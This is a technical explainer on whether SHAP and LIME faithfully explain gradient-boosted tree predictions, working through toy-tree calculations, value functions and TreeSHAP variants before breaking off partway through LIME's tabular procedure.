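# Do LIME and SHAP explain gradient-boosted trees faithfully? Local accuracy and feature attribution checked against a benchmark model

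## Explaining one prediction of a boosted tree model

Gradient-boosted decision trees are machine-learning models that predict by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. They work well on tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a feature of that case. XGBoost (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) is a widely used implementation. Its developers counted it in 17 of the 29 winning entries that the competition site Kaggle described on its blog in 2015.

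A boosted model can contain hundreds of trees, and reading through them will not show why the model expects a particular flight to leave 25 minutes late. Two common methods, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), explain a single prediction by giving each feature a share of it. An airline might learn, for example, that the late arrival of the incoming aircraft accounts for 15 of the 25 minutes. Gonçalves and de Carvalho (2025) reviewed 70 studies in *A Review of Interpretability Methods for Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* and recommended SHAP for ranking the features of boosted tree models. US law requires something similar of lenders, who must tell the people they turn down which factors counted most (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*). But the shares are themselves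 computed by an algorithm, and a plausible list of them can still be wrong about the model.

### From one tree to five hundred

A regression tree predicts a number by putting a case through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test, at a branching point called a node, compares one feature with a threshold, and the case goes left or right depending on the result. The case ends in a leaf, and the number in that leaf is the output. The tests divide the space of possible inputs into rectangular boxes, and the output is the same everywhere inside a box.

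Filom and colleagues give an example small enough to calculate by hand. Its two features, X1 and X2, both lie between −1 and 1.

| X1 | X2 | Share of the data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | 0.33 | 2.03 |
| positive | negative | 0.01 | 2.03 |
| negative | positive | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| positive | positive | 0.39 | 2.00 |

X1 makes no difference when X2 is negative, so a tree can compute the whole table with two tests. It tests X2 against zero at the root and, if X2 is positive, tests X1 against zero. The mean output is 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.27 × 1 + 0.39 × 2 = 1.74. The case to explain has X1 negative and X2 positive, so its prediction is 1.00, 0.74 below the mean.

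Another tree, the "X1-first tree", tests X1 at the root and X2 on both branches below. It gives exactly the same outputs as the previous tree, the "X2-first tree". Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the usual splitting criteria barely favor one tree over the other, which means training could easily produce either.

Boosting adds many such trees together:

$$F(x) = F_0 + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)$$

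Here $F_0$ is a starting prediction, the same for every case, $f_t(x)$ is the output of tree $t$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales every tree down. By default XGBoost sets $\eta$ to 0.3, limits trees to a depth of 6 and, for many kinds of task, estimates $F_0$ from the data. Learning all the trees at once is intractable, as XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains, so training freezes the trees it already has and adds one more. For each training case it computes $g$, the slope of the loss at the current prediction, and $h$, the curvature. The best score for a leaf is then

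$$w = -\frac{\sum g}{\sum h + \lambda}$$

with both sums running over the cases in that leaf. Under squared error this is just the average remaining error of those cases, which the penalty $\lambda$ pulls a little towards zero.

In the two-feature data, suppose $\lambda = 0$, $F_0 = 1.74$, $\eta = 0.1$ and the true values equal the outputs in the table. The case to explain starts with an error of −0.74, which is also the score of its leaf in tree 1. The model adds a tenth of that score, giving 1.74 − 0.074 = 1.666. Tree 2 fits the remaining −0.666 and brings the total to 1.599. Each tree reduces the error by a tenth, so after $t$ trees the prediction is $1 + 0.74 \times 0.9^t$, which is 1.26 after ten trees and 1.004 after fifty. The fifty trees together roughly reproduce the output of one tree, although none of their leaves has a score of 1.00.

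Real ensembles are far larger. The flight-delay model in Ahmed, Barua and colleagues (2023), *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*, has 500 trees of depth up to 7, with $\eta = 0.1$. Each tree was trained on a random half of the flights and a random half of the features. A tree of depth 7 has up to 128 leaves, so the ensemble can have up to 64,000 leaves, and a single forecast can take up to 3,500 comparisons.

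Length is only part of the difficulty. A leaf in tree 300 holds a correction to the running total of the previous 299 trees, so it can't be interpreted without that total. The same feature also appears in many trees with different thresholds, and its effect each time depends on the other tests along the path. Delgado-Panadero, Hernández-Lorca and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing local-explainability in Gradient Boosting Trees*, describe each tree as transparent but the sum as hard to make clear. Lundberg and Lee (2017) make a similar point in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. They argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, but an ensemble is too hard to understand for that and has to be explained by a simpler model that approximates it.

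### Global importance

The ensemble directly provides one summary, global feature importance, which is a single number per feature for the whole model. The usual measure, "gain", adds up how much every split on that feature reduced the training loss. The flight-delay model has 42 features, so this gives 42 numbers that are easy to sort.

It is less clear how meaningful the importance numbers are. In the two-feature example, the two trees make the same predictions but rank the features in opposite order. The outputs have a variance of 0.203, and each tree removes all of it. In the tree that splits on X2 first, the X2 split removes 0.043 and the X1 split removes 0.160, so X1 gets 79% of the importance. In the tree that splits on X1 first, the X1 split removes 0.045 and the X2 split removes 0.158, so X1 gets 22%.

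Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, found a related fault. They compared two small trees that score a patient from fever and cough, and gain gave cough lower importance in the tree whose output depended on it more. An ensemble that draws random subsets of features will contain trees that split on features in different orders, which should reduce the effect but may not cancel it.

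Even a sound global importance score would not explain a single prediction. X1 may get 79% of the importance, yet its value has no effect in the 34% of cases where X2 is negative. A traveller who asks why *this* flight is late needs a local attribution, which is a number for each feature that gives its share in one prediction.

### Additive explanations

SHAP and LIME both write their local attributions in one form, which Lundberg and Lee defined:

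$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j z_j$$

There are $M$ features, and $z_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is present, meaning that its value is known, and 0 if it is absent. The number $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$. The base value $\phi_0$ is the value of $g$ when every $z_j$ is 0, and in SHAP it is the average prediction. Local accuracy requires $g$ to equal the model's prediction when every $z_j$ is 1. Attributions in this form have the same unit as the prediction, so for a flight they are in minutes.

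In the two-feature case, the base value is 1.74 and the prediction is 1.00, so $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = -0.74$. Many splits satisfy this equation, such as giving the whole −0.74 to X1, giving it all to X2, or giving +5 to one and −5.74 to the other. The model's structure doesn't make any one split obvious either, because the low output requires both a negative X1 and a positive X2. The output is 2.03 when both are negative and 2.00 when both are positive.

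A natural way to divide the −0.74 is to follow the case down the tree and credit each change in the node average to the feature used in that split. Delgado-Panadero and colleagues do this for every tree in an ensemble and add up the results. In the X2-first tree, the average moves from 1.74 to 1.59 at the split on X2 and then to 1.00 at the split on X1, so X2 gets −0.15 and X1 gets −0.59. In the X1-first tree, X1 gets −0.17 and X2 gets −0.57. Both explanations sum to −0.74, but most of the credit goes to X1 in the first tree and to X2 in the second.

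The standard methods also disagree with one another on larger models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". For SHAP, the assumption that matters most is its value function, the rule for what the model outputs when only some features are known.

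### Three questions about an explanation

People who ask whether SHAP or LIME "works" may mean any of three questions, and a good answer to one does little to answer the others.

An explanation is locally accurate if it reproduces the model's output, which takes only addition to check. An explanation that misses the forecast by eight minutes is incomplete or wrong. But as the −0.74 shows, local accuracy is not enough to decide between different explanations that all add up to the output.

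An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model uses the features. Lundberg and Lee use the word more loosely when they describe LIME, to mean that the explanation's outputs are close to the model's. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows why the difference matters with a small regression tree that has two yes-or-no features. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is. If feature 1 is 0, the output is 3/2 or −1/2, depending on feature 2. When both features are 1, the base value is 3/4 and the SHAP values are 0 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2. These sum to exactly 1, the tree's output. Yet changing feature 2 alone leaves the output at 1, and the output can change only if feature 1 does.

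Feature 1 gets a SHAP value of 0 because learning it before feature 2 raises the expected output by 1/4, learning it afterwards lowers it by 1/4, and SHAP averages the two. The 0 is correct as an average over both orders, but a reader who takes it to mean that the model ignored feature 1 is badly misled. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that this way of setting up Shapley values is flawed. Their example shows that attributions can have exactly the right sum and still give a ranking that most people would read the wrong way round. How often this happens in an ensemble of 500 trees has to be tested empirically.

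Researchers also disagree about what "how the model uses the features" covers. Delgado-Panadero and colleagues want attributions that follow the internal decisions of the trees. To test this, they added a near-duplicate of the strongest feature to the training data, retrained with several random seeds, and expected the attributions to follow whatever the new trees did, biased or not. Filom and colleagues hold that two models with identical outputs should get identical attributions, which would make the contradictory shares from the X2-first and X1-first trees a defect. For people who only receive the forecasts, the second position seems better, because they can't tell from a forecast which of the two trees produced it. An engineer debugging the training run may reasonably prefer attributions that follow the trees' internal decisions.

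An explanation can be faithful to a model without reflecting what drives the outcome in reality, because the model itself can be mistaken. Suppose a flight delay model relies on the airline's name because one airline mostly flies from a congested airport. A faithful attribution gives that airline a large share of the predicted delay, but moving the flight to another carrier at the same airport might not shorten the delay. The causal effect of a feature is how the outcome would change if somebody intervened and changed that feature. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference data, and that a causal reading needs assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state.

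Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to test because nobody has a list of correct attributions for a large ensemble, and many people skip the test. *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (Islam, Weber and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 81% of the works that presented a machine-learning application as explainable had not measured the quality of the explanations.

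One way to work around the missing list is to use a second model for the same task, one whose computation a person can follow from input to output. If that model also predicts well, its feature attributions can serve as a reference for SHAP and LIME. Ahmed and colleagues did this for flight delays, with a model that forecasts from the most similar past flights. But the reference describes the transparent model, not the trees. If the SHAP ranking differs from the reference, SHAP may have misdescribed the ensemble, or the two models may both forecast well using different features.

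## How SHAP values are computed for a tree ensemble

SHAP divides a prediction among the features with a rule from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the amount divided is the prediction for one case minus the average prediction. In the two-feature example, that difference is −0.74.

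The rule works on the value function, $v(S)$, where $S$ is the set of known features. In the example, $v$ is 1.74 with no known features and 1.00 with both. Now suppose someone learns the features one at a time and credits each with the change in $v$ when its value arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the SHAP value of a feature is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

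Here $N$ is the set of all $M$ features, and the sum runs over every set $S$ that leaves out feature $i$. The fraction is the share of the $M!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Two features have only two orders, so the formula for X1 shrinks to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

Two of the four numbers in it, 1.74 and 1.00, are fixed. The other two are the outputs when only X1 is known and when only X2 is known. Most of the disagreement about SHAP concerns such outputs.

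### The properties behind the formula

Lundberg and Lee justified the formula by three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness requires an attribution of 0 for any feature missing from the input, and is included mainly so that Shapley's mathematics applies to this setting. Consistency requires that if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are known, its attribution is not lower in the first model.

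Crediting each change in the node average along a case's path to the feature split on violates consistency. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* with two trees that split on fever and cough. Tree A outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, and it splits on fever first. Tree B gives the same outputs plus 10 for anyone with a cough, and it splits on cough first. If each combination of symptoms covers a quarter of the patients, following the path gives cough 40 points in tree A and 25 in tree B for a patient with both symptoms, even though cough matters more in tree B. The SHAP value for cough correctly rises from 30 to 35.

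They also showed tree A to 34 online workers and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, the same as SHAP's. This is mild evidence that SHAP's rule matches intuition on a tree with two features, but people may have much weaker intuitions about 42 interacting features.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among additive explanations, only Shapley values have all three properties. This theorem doesn't make SHAP values unique, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. As Sarpong and Commey point out, it assumes a fixed value function and leaves the choice of that function open. Two analysts who choose different value functions can report different SHAP values for the same prediction of the same model, and both explanations can have all three properties.

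### Averaging over the unknown features

Most models can't run on an input with arbitrary features missing, so a value function has to average the model's output over possible values of the unknown features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two standard ways to do this.

The observational value function averages over cases that share the known values:

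$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

The interventional value function keeps the known values of the explained case and fills in the rest from background data, regardless of whether the combination is plausible:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

In this formula, $\bar S$ stands for the unknown features. The two functions give the same answer when the features are independent, but they can differ when features are correlated, even on whether the model uses a feature.

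Suppose a model predicts a delay of 2 minutes for each unit of airport congestion and ignores the hour of departure. Both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. For a flight with a value of 1 on both features, the model predicts a delay of 2 minutes, and interventional SHAP attributes all of it to congestion. Under the observational function, learning the hour first raises the expected congestion from 0 to 0.8 and the expected delay from 0 to 1.6 minutes, while learning it after congestion adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 0.8 minutes to the hour of departure and leaves 1.2 for congestion.

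Chen and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without body mass index, using data on 25,535 people from a US health survey. Observational SHAP still attributed part of the predictions to body mass index because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. This does not violate missingness, because that property applies to features missing from the input, not from the model. Chen and colleagues also consider the effect useful because it can reveal that a model relies on a sensitive feature through its proxies.

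Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the observational function. Computing it requires the distribution of the unknown features given every possible set of known ones, which is hard to estimate from data, so they proposed approximating it by assuming that the features are independent. In practice, this replaces the observational function with the interventional one.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm that Lundberg and Lee introduced, works for any model because it uses only the model's predictions. It goes through these steps for each case:

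1. Draw a coalition, meaning a set of features to treat as known.
2. Copy the case's values for those features into every row of the background data, run the model on the resulting rows, and average the outputs. The average is $v(S)$ for that coalition.
3. Give the coalition a weight that depends only on its size.
4. After drawing enough coalitions, fit a weighted linear regression that predicts $v(S)$ from a 0 or 1 for each feature. The coefficients are the SHAP values.

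For a coalition of $s$ features out of $M$, the weight is

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M-s)}$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, the regression returns exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which in practice means constraining the intercept to equal the base value and the coefficients to sum to the prediction minus the base value. So the base value and KernelSHAP's attributions add up to the prediction, however few coalitions it samples.

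The two-feature example can be worked by hand. With X1 fixed at its negative value, the model outputs 2.03 for the 34% of background rows with a negative X2 and 1.00 for the other 66%, averaging 1.350. With X2 fixed at its positive value, it outputs 1.00 for 60% of the rows and 2.00 for the other 40%, averaging 1.400. Relative to the base value of 1.740, fixing only X1 changes the average output by −0.390, and fixing only X2 changes it by −0.340. These changes add up to −0.730, but under the constraint the attributions must sum to −0.740. Both coalitions have the same weight, so the regression splits the remaining −0.010 equally, giving −0.395 for X1 and −0.345 for X2.

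With 42 features there are 2^42 coalitions, or about 4.4 trillion. According to SHAP's documentation, KernelSHAP by default evaluates 2,132 of them (twice the number of features plus 2,048), or about one in two billion. This is less of a problem than it sounds because the weights are uneven. The 42 coalitions with a single feature have a combined weight of 1, while the 538 billion coalitions of 21 features have a combined weight of 0.09. Even so, with 100 background rows the default requires 213,200 forecasts for one explanation, which could take about 750 million comparisons in the flight-delay model.

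Since version 0.47 of the SHAP package, KernelSHAP has selected only the top ten features by default. In a model with 42 features, at least 32 therefore get a SHAP value of exactly 0, even if the trees use them. The remaining values still sum to the correct total, so checking the sum will not reveal the omission.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, describe a method that can give more accurate estimates from the same number of model runs. They fit an XGBoost model to the sampled values of $v(S)$, compute that model's exact Shapley values, and then use the sampled coalitions to correct for its errors. Across eight datasets, the error of their estimators was up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's, although the tree-based version did worse than KernelSHAP with few samples. For a tree ensemble, however, Shapley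 values can be computed without sampling coalitions.

### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

A tree contains the information needed to compute a value function exactly, because each node stores how many training cases passed through it. Lundberg, Erion and Lee used these counts in TreeSHAP, the algorithm behind most SHAP plots of boosted trees. Its path-dependent value function starts at the root and applies one rule at each node:

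$$v(S;\text{node}) = \begin{cases} \text{the leaf's score} & \text{at a leaf} \\ v(S;\text{the branch the case takes}) & \text{if the split feature is in } S \\ \dfrac{n_L}{n}\,v(S;\text{left}) + \dfrac{n_R}{n}\,v(S;\text{right}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At a split on a known feature, the calculation follows the branch the case takes. If the feature is unknown, it averages the results from both branches with weights $n_L/n$ and $n_R/n$, where $n$ is the number of training cases at the node, and $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers that went left and right.

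In the X2-first tree, suppose only X1 is known. The root tests X2, so the calculation averages both sides. The negative side holds 34% of the training cases and outputs 2.03. The positive side holds 66% and goes on to test X1, which is known to be negative, so it outputs 1.00. The average is 1.350. If only X2 is known, the calculation goes straight to the positive side and has to average over X1 there. Of the cases in that node, 41% have a negative X1 and 59% a positive one, which gives 1.591. Putting these into the Shapley formula gives

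$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1.350 - 1.740) + \tfrac12(1.000 - 1.591) = -0.490$$

and −0.250 for X2.

The same steps give different SHAP values in the X1-first tree. With only X1 known, the calculation follows the negative branch, where 55% of the cases have a negative X2 and 45% a positive one, giving 1.567. With only X2 known, it averages over X1 at the root with weights of 60% and 40%, giving 1.400. The SHAP values are now −0.287 for X1 and −0.453 for X2. They sum to −0.740, as in the other tree, but X2 is now the more important feature instead of X1.

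This happens because knowing a feature changes the averaging weights only at splits below it. In the X2-first tree, knowing X2 sends the calculation into a node whose counts already reflect the correlation between the features. Knowing X1 doesn't have this effect, because the calculation has already averaged over X2 at the root before it reaches the test on X1. So in this example the path-dependent function behaves like the observational function for the feature at the root and like the interventional function for the feature below it. Filom and colleagues show in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that the path-dependent function does not converge to either one, even with unlimited training data.

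TreeSHAP became popular because it is fast. Applying the rule separately to every set of features would take on the order of $TL2^M$ operations, where $T$ is the number of trees and $L$ the maximum number of leaves in a tree. For the flight-delay model, that is about 3 × 10^17. TreeSHAP instead goes through each tree once and tracks what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each branch. It tracks each size separately because the Shapley weights depend on size. This takes on the order of $TLD^2$ operations, where $D$ is the maximum depth, or about 3 million for the same model. TreeSHAP then adds up the values for the trees, because the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values. In 2018, explaining one prediction of an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

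### Interventional TreeSHAP

The interventional version of TreeSHAP compares the case with one background row at a time. At each split, if the case and the row would take the same branch, the calculation follows it. If they would take different branches, it follows both and records the feature that separated them. Each leaf it reaches corresponds to a particular mixture of values from the case and the row, and a short formula turns the leaf's score into credit for the features involved. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) proved that this works, years after the software came out.

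In the two-feature example there are only four kinds of background row.

- In 39% of the rows, both features are positive. The case differs only in X1 and its output is 1.00 lower, so X1 gets −1.00.
- In 33%, both are negative. The case differs only in X2 and its output is 1.03 lower, so X2 gets −1.03.
- In 27%, the row matches the case and neither feature gets anything.
- In 1%, X1 is positive and X2 negative, so both differ. The total of −1.03 splits into −0.50 for X1 and −0.53 for X2.

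The weighted averages are −0.395 for X1 and −0.345 for X2, which match the KernelSHAP regression above. The calculation doesn't depend on which feature the tree tests at the root, so the X1-first and X2-first trees get the same explanation.

The computation takes on the order of $TL$ operations per background row. For the flight-delay model, that is about 6 million operations with 100 rows and 64 million with 1,000. According to SHAP's documentation, 100 to 1,000 random rows are a good size. Filom and colleagues consider that size a weakness, because the expected squared error of the estimate shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of rows, so ten times as many rows reduce the typical error by a factor of about three. The choice of rows also changes what the SHAP values explain, because the base value is the average prediction over the background data. An explanation based on winter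 flights divides up the gap between the prediction for this flight and the average prediction for winter flights.

For CatBoost, a boosting library whose trees apply the same test across each level, Filom and colleagues derived a formula that needs no background sample. It averages over the entire training set using only counts and leaf scores stored in the model. XGBoost's trees do not have this symmetry, and their stored counts are generally not detailed enough for the formula.

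### One prediction, several explanations

The table compares the value functions on the same case, which has a prediction of 1.00. It also includes the "Eject" function from *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021). This function follows the case down the tree until it meets a split on an unknown feature, then returns the average at that node. The observational row assumes that only the sign of one feature carries information about the other.

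| Value function | Tree | Output, only X1 known | Output, only X2 known | SHAP value of X1 | SHAP value of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | X2-first | 1.350 | 1.591 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent | X1-first | 1.567 | 1.400 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional | either | 1.350 | 1.400 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Observational | either | 1.567 | 1.591 | −0.382 | −0.358 |
| Eject | X2-first | 1.740 | 1.591 | −0.295 | −0.445 |
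| Eject | X1-first | 1.567 | 1.740 | −0.457 | −0.283 |

The attributions in every row sum to −0.740. The interventional and observational functions roughly agree and attribute slightly more to X1. The path-dependent function attributes more to the feature lower in the tree, while Eject attributes more to the feature at the root.

In the two-feature example, the top feature under path-dependent SHAP switches for at least 27% of the data. This may overstate the problem for a real ensemble, because the example has a single tree and strongly dependent features. If the features were independent, the path-dependent function would match the interventional one computed on the training data. As with gain, averaging over many trees should also reduce the effect.

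The real-data evidence is more reassuring. Campbell and colleagues computed SHAP values for models of breast cancer outcomes and ten-year mortality, including an XGBoost model with 100 trees. The path-dependent and interventional values differed much less from each other than either did from Eject. This doesn't establish that the two always agree, because Eject differs from both by a lot. For some patients, path-dependent SHAP gave age a share about 50% larger than Eject did.

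Campbell and colleagues prefer Eject because it gives 0 to any feature that is not tested on the case's path through the tree. In the X2-first tree, a case with two negative values is never tested on X1, but interventional SHAP still gives X1 a share of −0.195 because a negative X1 lowers the output for other cases. That is strange to anyone who wants to explain this one path. However, the X1-first tree tests X1 on every case, so Eject gives X1 a nonzero share there, and the objection to path-dependent SHAP also applies to Eject.

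SHAP values can also change when the structure of the tree stays the same. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* that, for a fixed tree, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf scores. In the X2-first tree, the path-dependent value of X1 for the explained case is 0.49 × (1.00 − 2.00) = −0.49, where 1.00 and 2.00 are the scores of two leaves. If a few more training cases raised the higher score to 2.10, X1's value would become −0.54. Zhu and colleagues add a small number of imaginary cases to the leaves of classification trees and random forests and report the resulting range for each SHAP value. The range is wide for some people in their data.

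### Defaults in SHAP and XGBoost

TreeExplainer's default value function has changed over time, so the phrase "we used TreeSHAP" does not identify which one a study used. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presented the TreeExplainer software, which then used the path-dependent function by default. The package later switched its default to interventional. Since version 0.47 the setting has been "auto", which means interventional if the user supplies background data and path-dependent if not. The choice between `TreeExplainer(model)` and `TreeExplainer(model, data)` can therefore change the ranking of the features, as it does in the X1-first tree.

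XGBoost's built-in SHAP function is path-dependent. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) note in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that the SHAP package calls this function to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models. They describe path-dependent SHAP as the most widely used variant in practice. The Python library shapiq, which also computes feature interactions, defaults to path-dependent values too. So most people who explain a boosted model without choosing a value function will get one that depends on how the trees are arranged.

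### The 2026 algorithms

XGBoost 3.3.0, released in June 2026, replaced the original TreeSHAP with Quadrature-TreeSHAP, a new algorithm that computes the same path-dependent values (XGBoost release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*, 2026).

It starts from the fact that each leaf's contribution to $v(S)$ is a product. Let $c$ be the leaf's score. For each feature $j$ on the path to the leaf, let $w_j$ be the share of training cases that passed the tests on that feature, and let $o_j$ be 1 if the explained case passes them and 0 if not. A known feature puts $o_j$ into the product and an unknown one puts in $w_j$. Averaging over all orders of the features turns out to be the same as including every other feature with probability $p$ and then averaging over all values of $p$ between 0 and 1. Because the contribution is a product, the result for one leaf is a single integral:

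$$\phi_i = c\,(o_i - w_i)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i}\bigl[(1-p)\,w_j + p\,o_j\bigr]\,dp$$

In the X2-first tree, X1 appears on the paths to two leaves. For the leaf with a score of 1.00, the integral for X1 contains only X2, with $w = 0.66$ and $o = 1$, and equals 0.83. Multiplying it by $1 - 0.409 = 0.591$ gives the leaf's contribution to the SHAP value of X1, 0.490. The leaf with a score of 2.00 contributes $2 \times (0 - 0.591) \times 0.83 = -0.981$. The two contributions sum to −0.490, as before.

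The expression inside the integral is a polynomial in $p$, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature can integrate it exactly by evaluating it at a few well-chosen points. In the example, a single point at $p = 0.5$ gives the exact 0.83. In general, a path with $d$ different features needs $d/2$ points, rounded up. Quadrature-TreeSHAP always uses eight, which is exact for up to 16 different features on a path. The flight-delay model, with its depth limit of 7, would need only four. For deeper trees, Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight points were still enough to reach the precision of XGBoost's 32-bit output.

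Because the number of points is fixed, a processor can work on several at once. On 12 XGBoost benchmarks, the new algorithm ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on CPUs and 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as the earlier GPU version. It also accumulates less rounding error.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov et al., 2026) applies the same integral to a broader class of models whose value functions are sums of products, including tree ensembles with the interventional value function. The user chooses an acceptable error, and the method calculates beforehand how many integration points will guarantee it. On a survival model with 396,065 features, exact SHAP values took about five minutes per explanation on a GPU. Allowing an error of one millionth reduced this to 0.36 seconds. The guarantee covers only the numerical integration, not the error from a small background sample.

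Neither algorithm helps in choosing a value function. Quadrature-TreeSHAP is faster but returns the same values, −0.490 and −0.250 for the X2-first tree and −0.287 and −0.453 for the X1-first tree.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right value function depends on what the explanation is for. They call an interventional explanation "true to the model" because only features the model uses can receive credit, and an observational explanation "true to the data" because it spreads credit over all the features that carry information about the outcome.

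"True to the Model or True to the Data?" compares interventional and conditional SHAP on two tasks. The first uses a linear model of loan defaults trained on data from the lending platform LendingClub. Each applicant's features were ranked by SHAP value, and up to ten of them were set to their averages in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is partly true by construction, because interventional SHAP values for a linear model are exactly the changes caused by setting each feature to its mean. Interventional SHAP still makes sense for rejected applicants, who gain nothing from changing a feature that the lender's model ignores.

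The other task was to find the genes that affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukemia and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by observational SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP. A biologist doing this task cares about the genes rather than the model, and wants a gene to get credit even if the model happened to drop it. Chen and colleagues could also spread the credit without changing the value function, by switching to a linear model that keeps correlated genes together, which suggests that the problem lay partly in the model.

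Both experiments used linear models, and neither included the path-dependent function that most users of boosted trees get. In the two-feature example, path-dependent SHAP describes neither the model's input-output behavior nor the data. It ranks the features differently for two trees that always give the same output, and it changes even when the data stay the same.

Interventional SHAP is the natural choice for checking whether an explanation matches what an ensemble computes. A serious weakness is that it fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, which can produce cases that never occur. For example, a model that predicts flight delays from distance and scheduled duration might have to make a prediction for a 300-kilometer flight scheduled to take eleven hours. Chen and colleagues report that other researchers had objected to evaluating a model on such "impossible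 data points".

The two-feature table shows how much weight such points can get. Suppose both features are positive in the case to explain. To compute the output with only X1 known, interventional SHAP combines the positive X1 with the X2 of each background row. Because 34% of those rows have a negative X2, the combination of a positive X1 and a negative X2 gets 34% of the weight, although it makes up 1% of the data. The observational function would give it 2.5%. Path-dependent SHAP doesn't reliably avoid the problem, since it gives the combination 34% in the X2-first tree and 2.5% in the X1-first tree.

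In this example the harm is small, because the model outputs 2.03 for the rare combination and 2.00 for the common one next to it. In an ensemble, the output for a rare combination is the sum of whichever leaves it falls into, and training did little to make that sum sensible. Defenders of interventional SHAP can reply that these outputs are part of the function the model computes, so an explanation of the model should include them. That is fair if the goal is to describe the function everywhere, but less convincing to a traveller who wants to know about one real flight. Part of each feature's share may reflect forecasts for flights that could not exist, and the SHAP values alone do not show how large that part is.

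## How LIME fits a local linear model to a tree ensemble

LIME runs the ensemble on thousands of altered versions of a case, gives more weight to those more similar to the original, and fits a linear model to the outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Unlike KernelSHAP, LIME doesn't constrain its regression to match the ensemble's prediction for the case, so the intercept and feature contributions may not add up to that prediction.

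Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, defined the explanation of a case $x$ as the simple model $g$ that minimizes a weighted error plus a penalty:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the ensemble, each $z$ is an altered version of the case, and $z'$ describes $z$ with a 0 or 1 for each feature. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets farther from the case. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the explanation short. In their experiments on text and images, they capped the number of nonzero coefficients. Their Python library has a version for tabular data that differs from the paper's method in several steps.

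### The procedure for tabular data

The documentation of LIME lists the defaults, and the library's source file *lime tabular* contains the calculation. With the default settings, LIME explains a regression model in seven steps:

1. Cut each numeric feature at the quartiles of the training data. This gives four bins, each with about a quarter of the training rows.
2. Draw 5,000 new rows. For each feature separately, pick a bin at random in proportion to its share of the training rows, then draw a value from a normal distribution truncated to that bin. The first row is the case itself.
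3. Describe each row with zeros and ones. A feature gets a 1 if its value is in the same bin as the case's value.
4. Run the ensemble on all the rows.
5. Weight each row by its closeness to the case.
6. Fit a regression with all the features and keep the ten with the largest coefficients. (If the user asks for six or fewer features, LIME adds them one at a time instead.)
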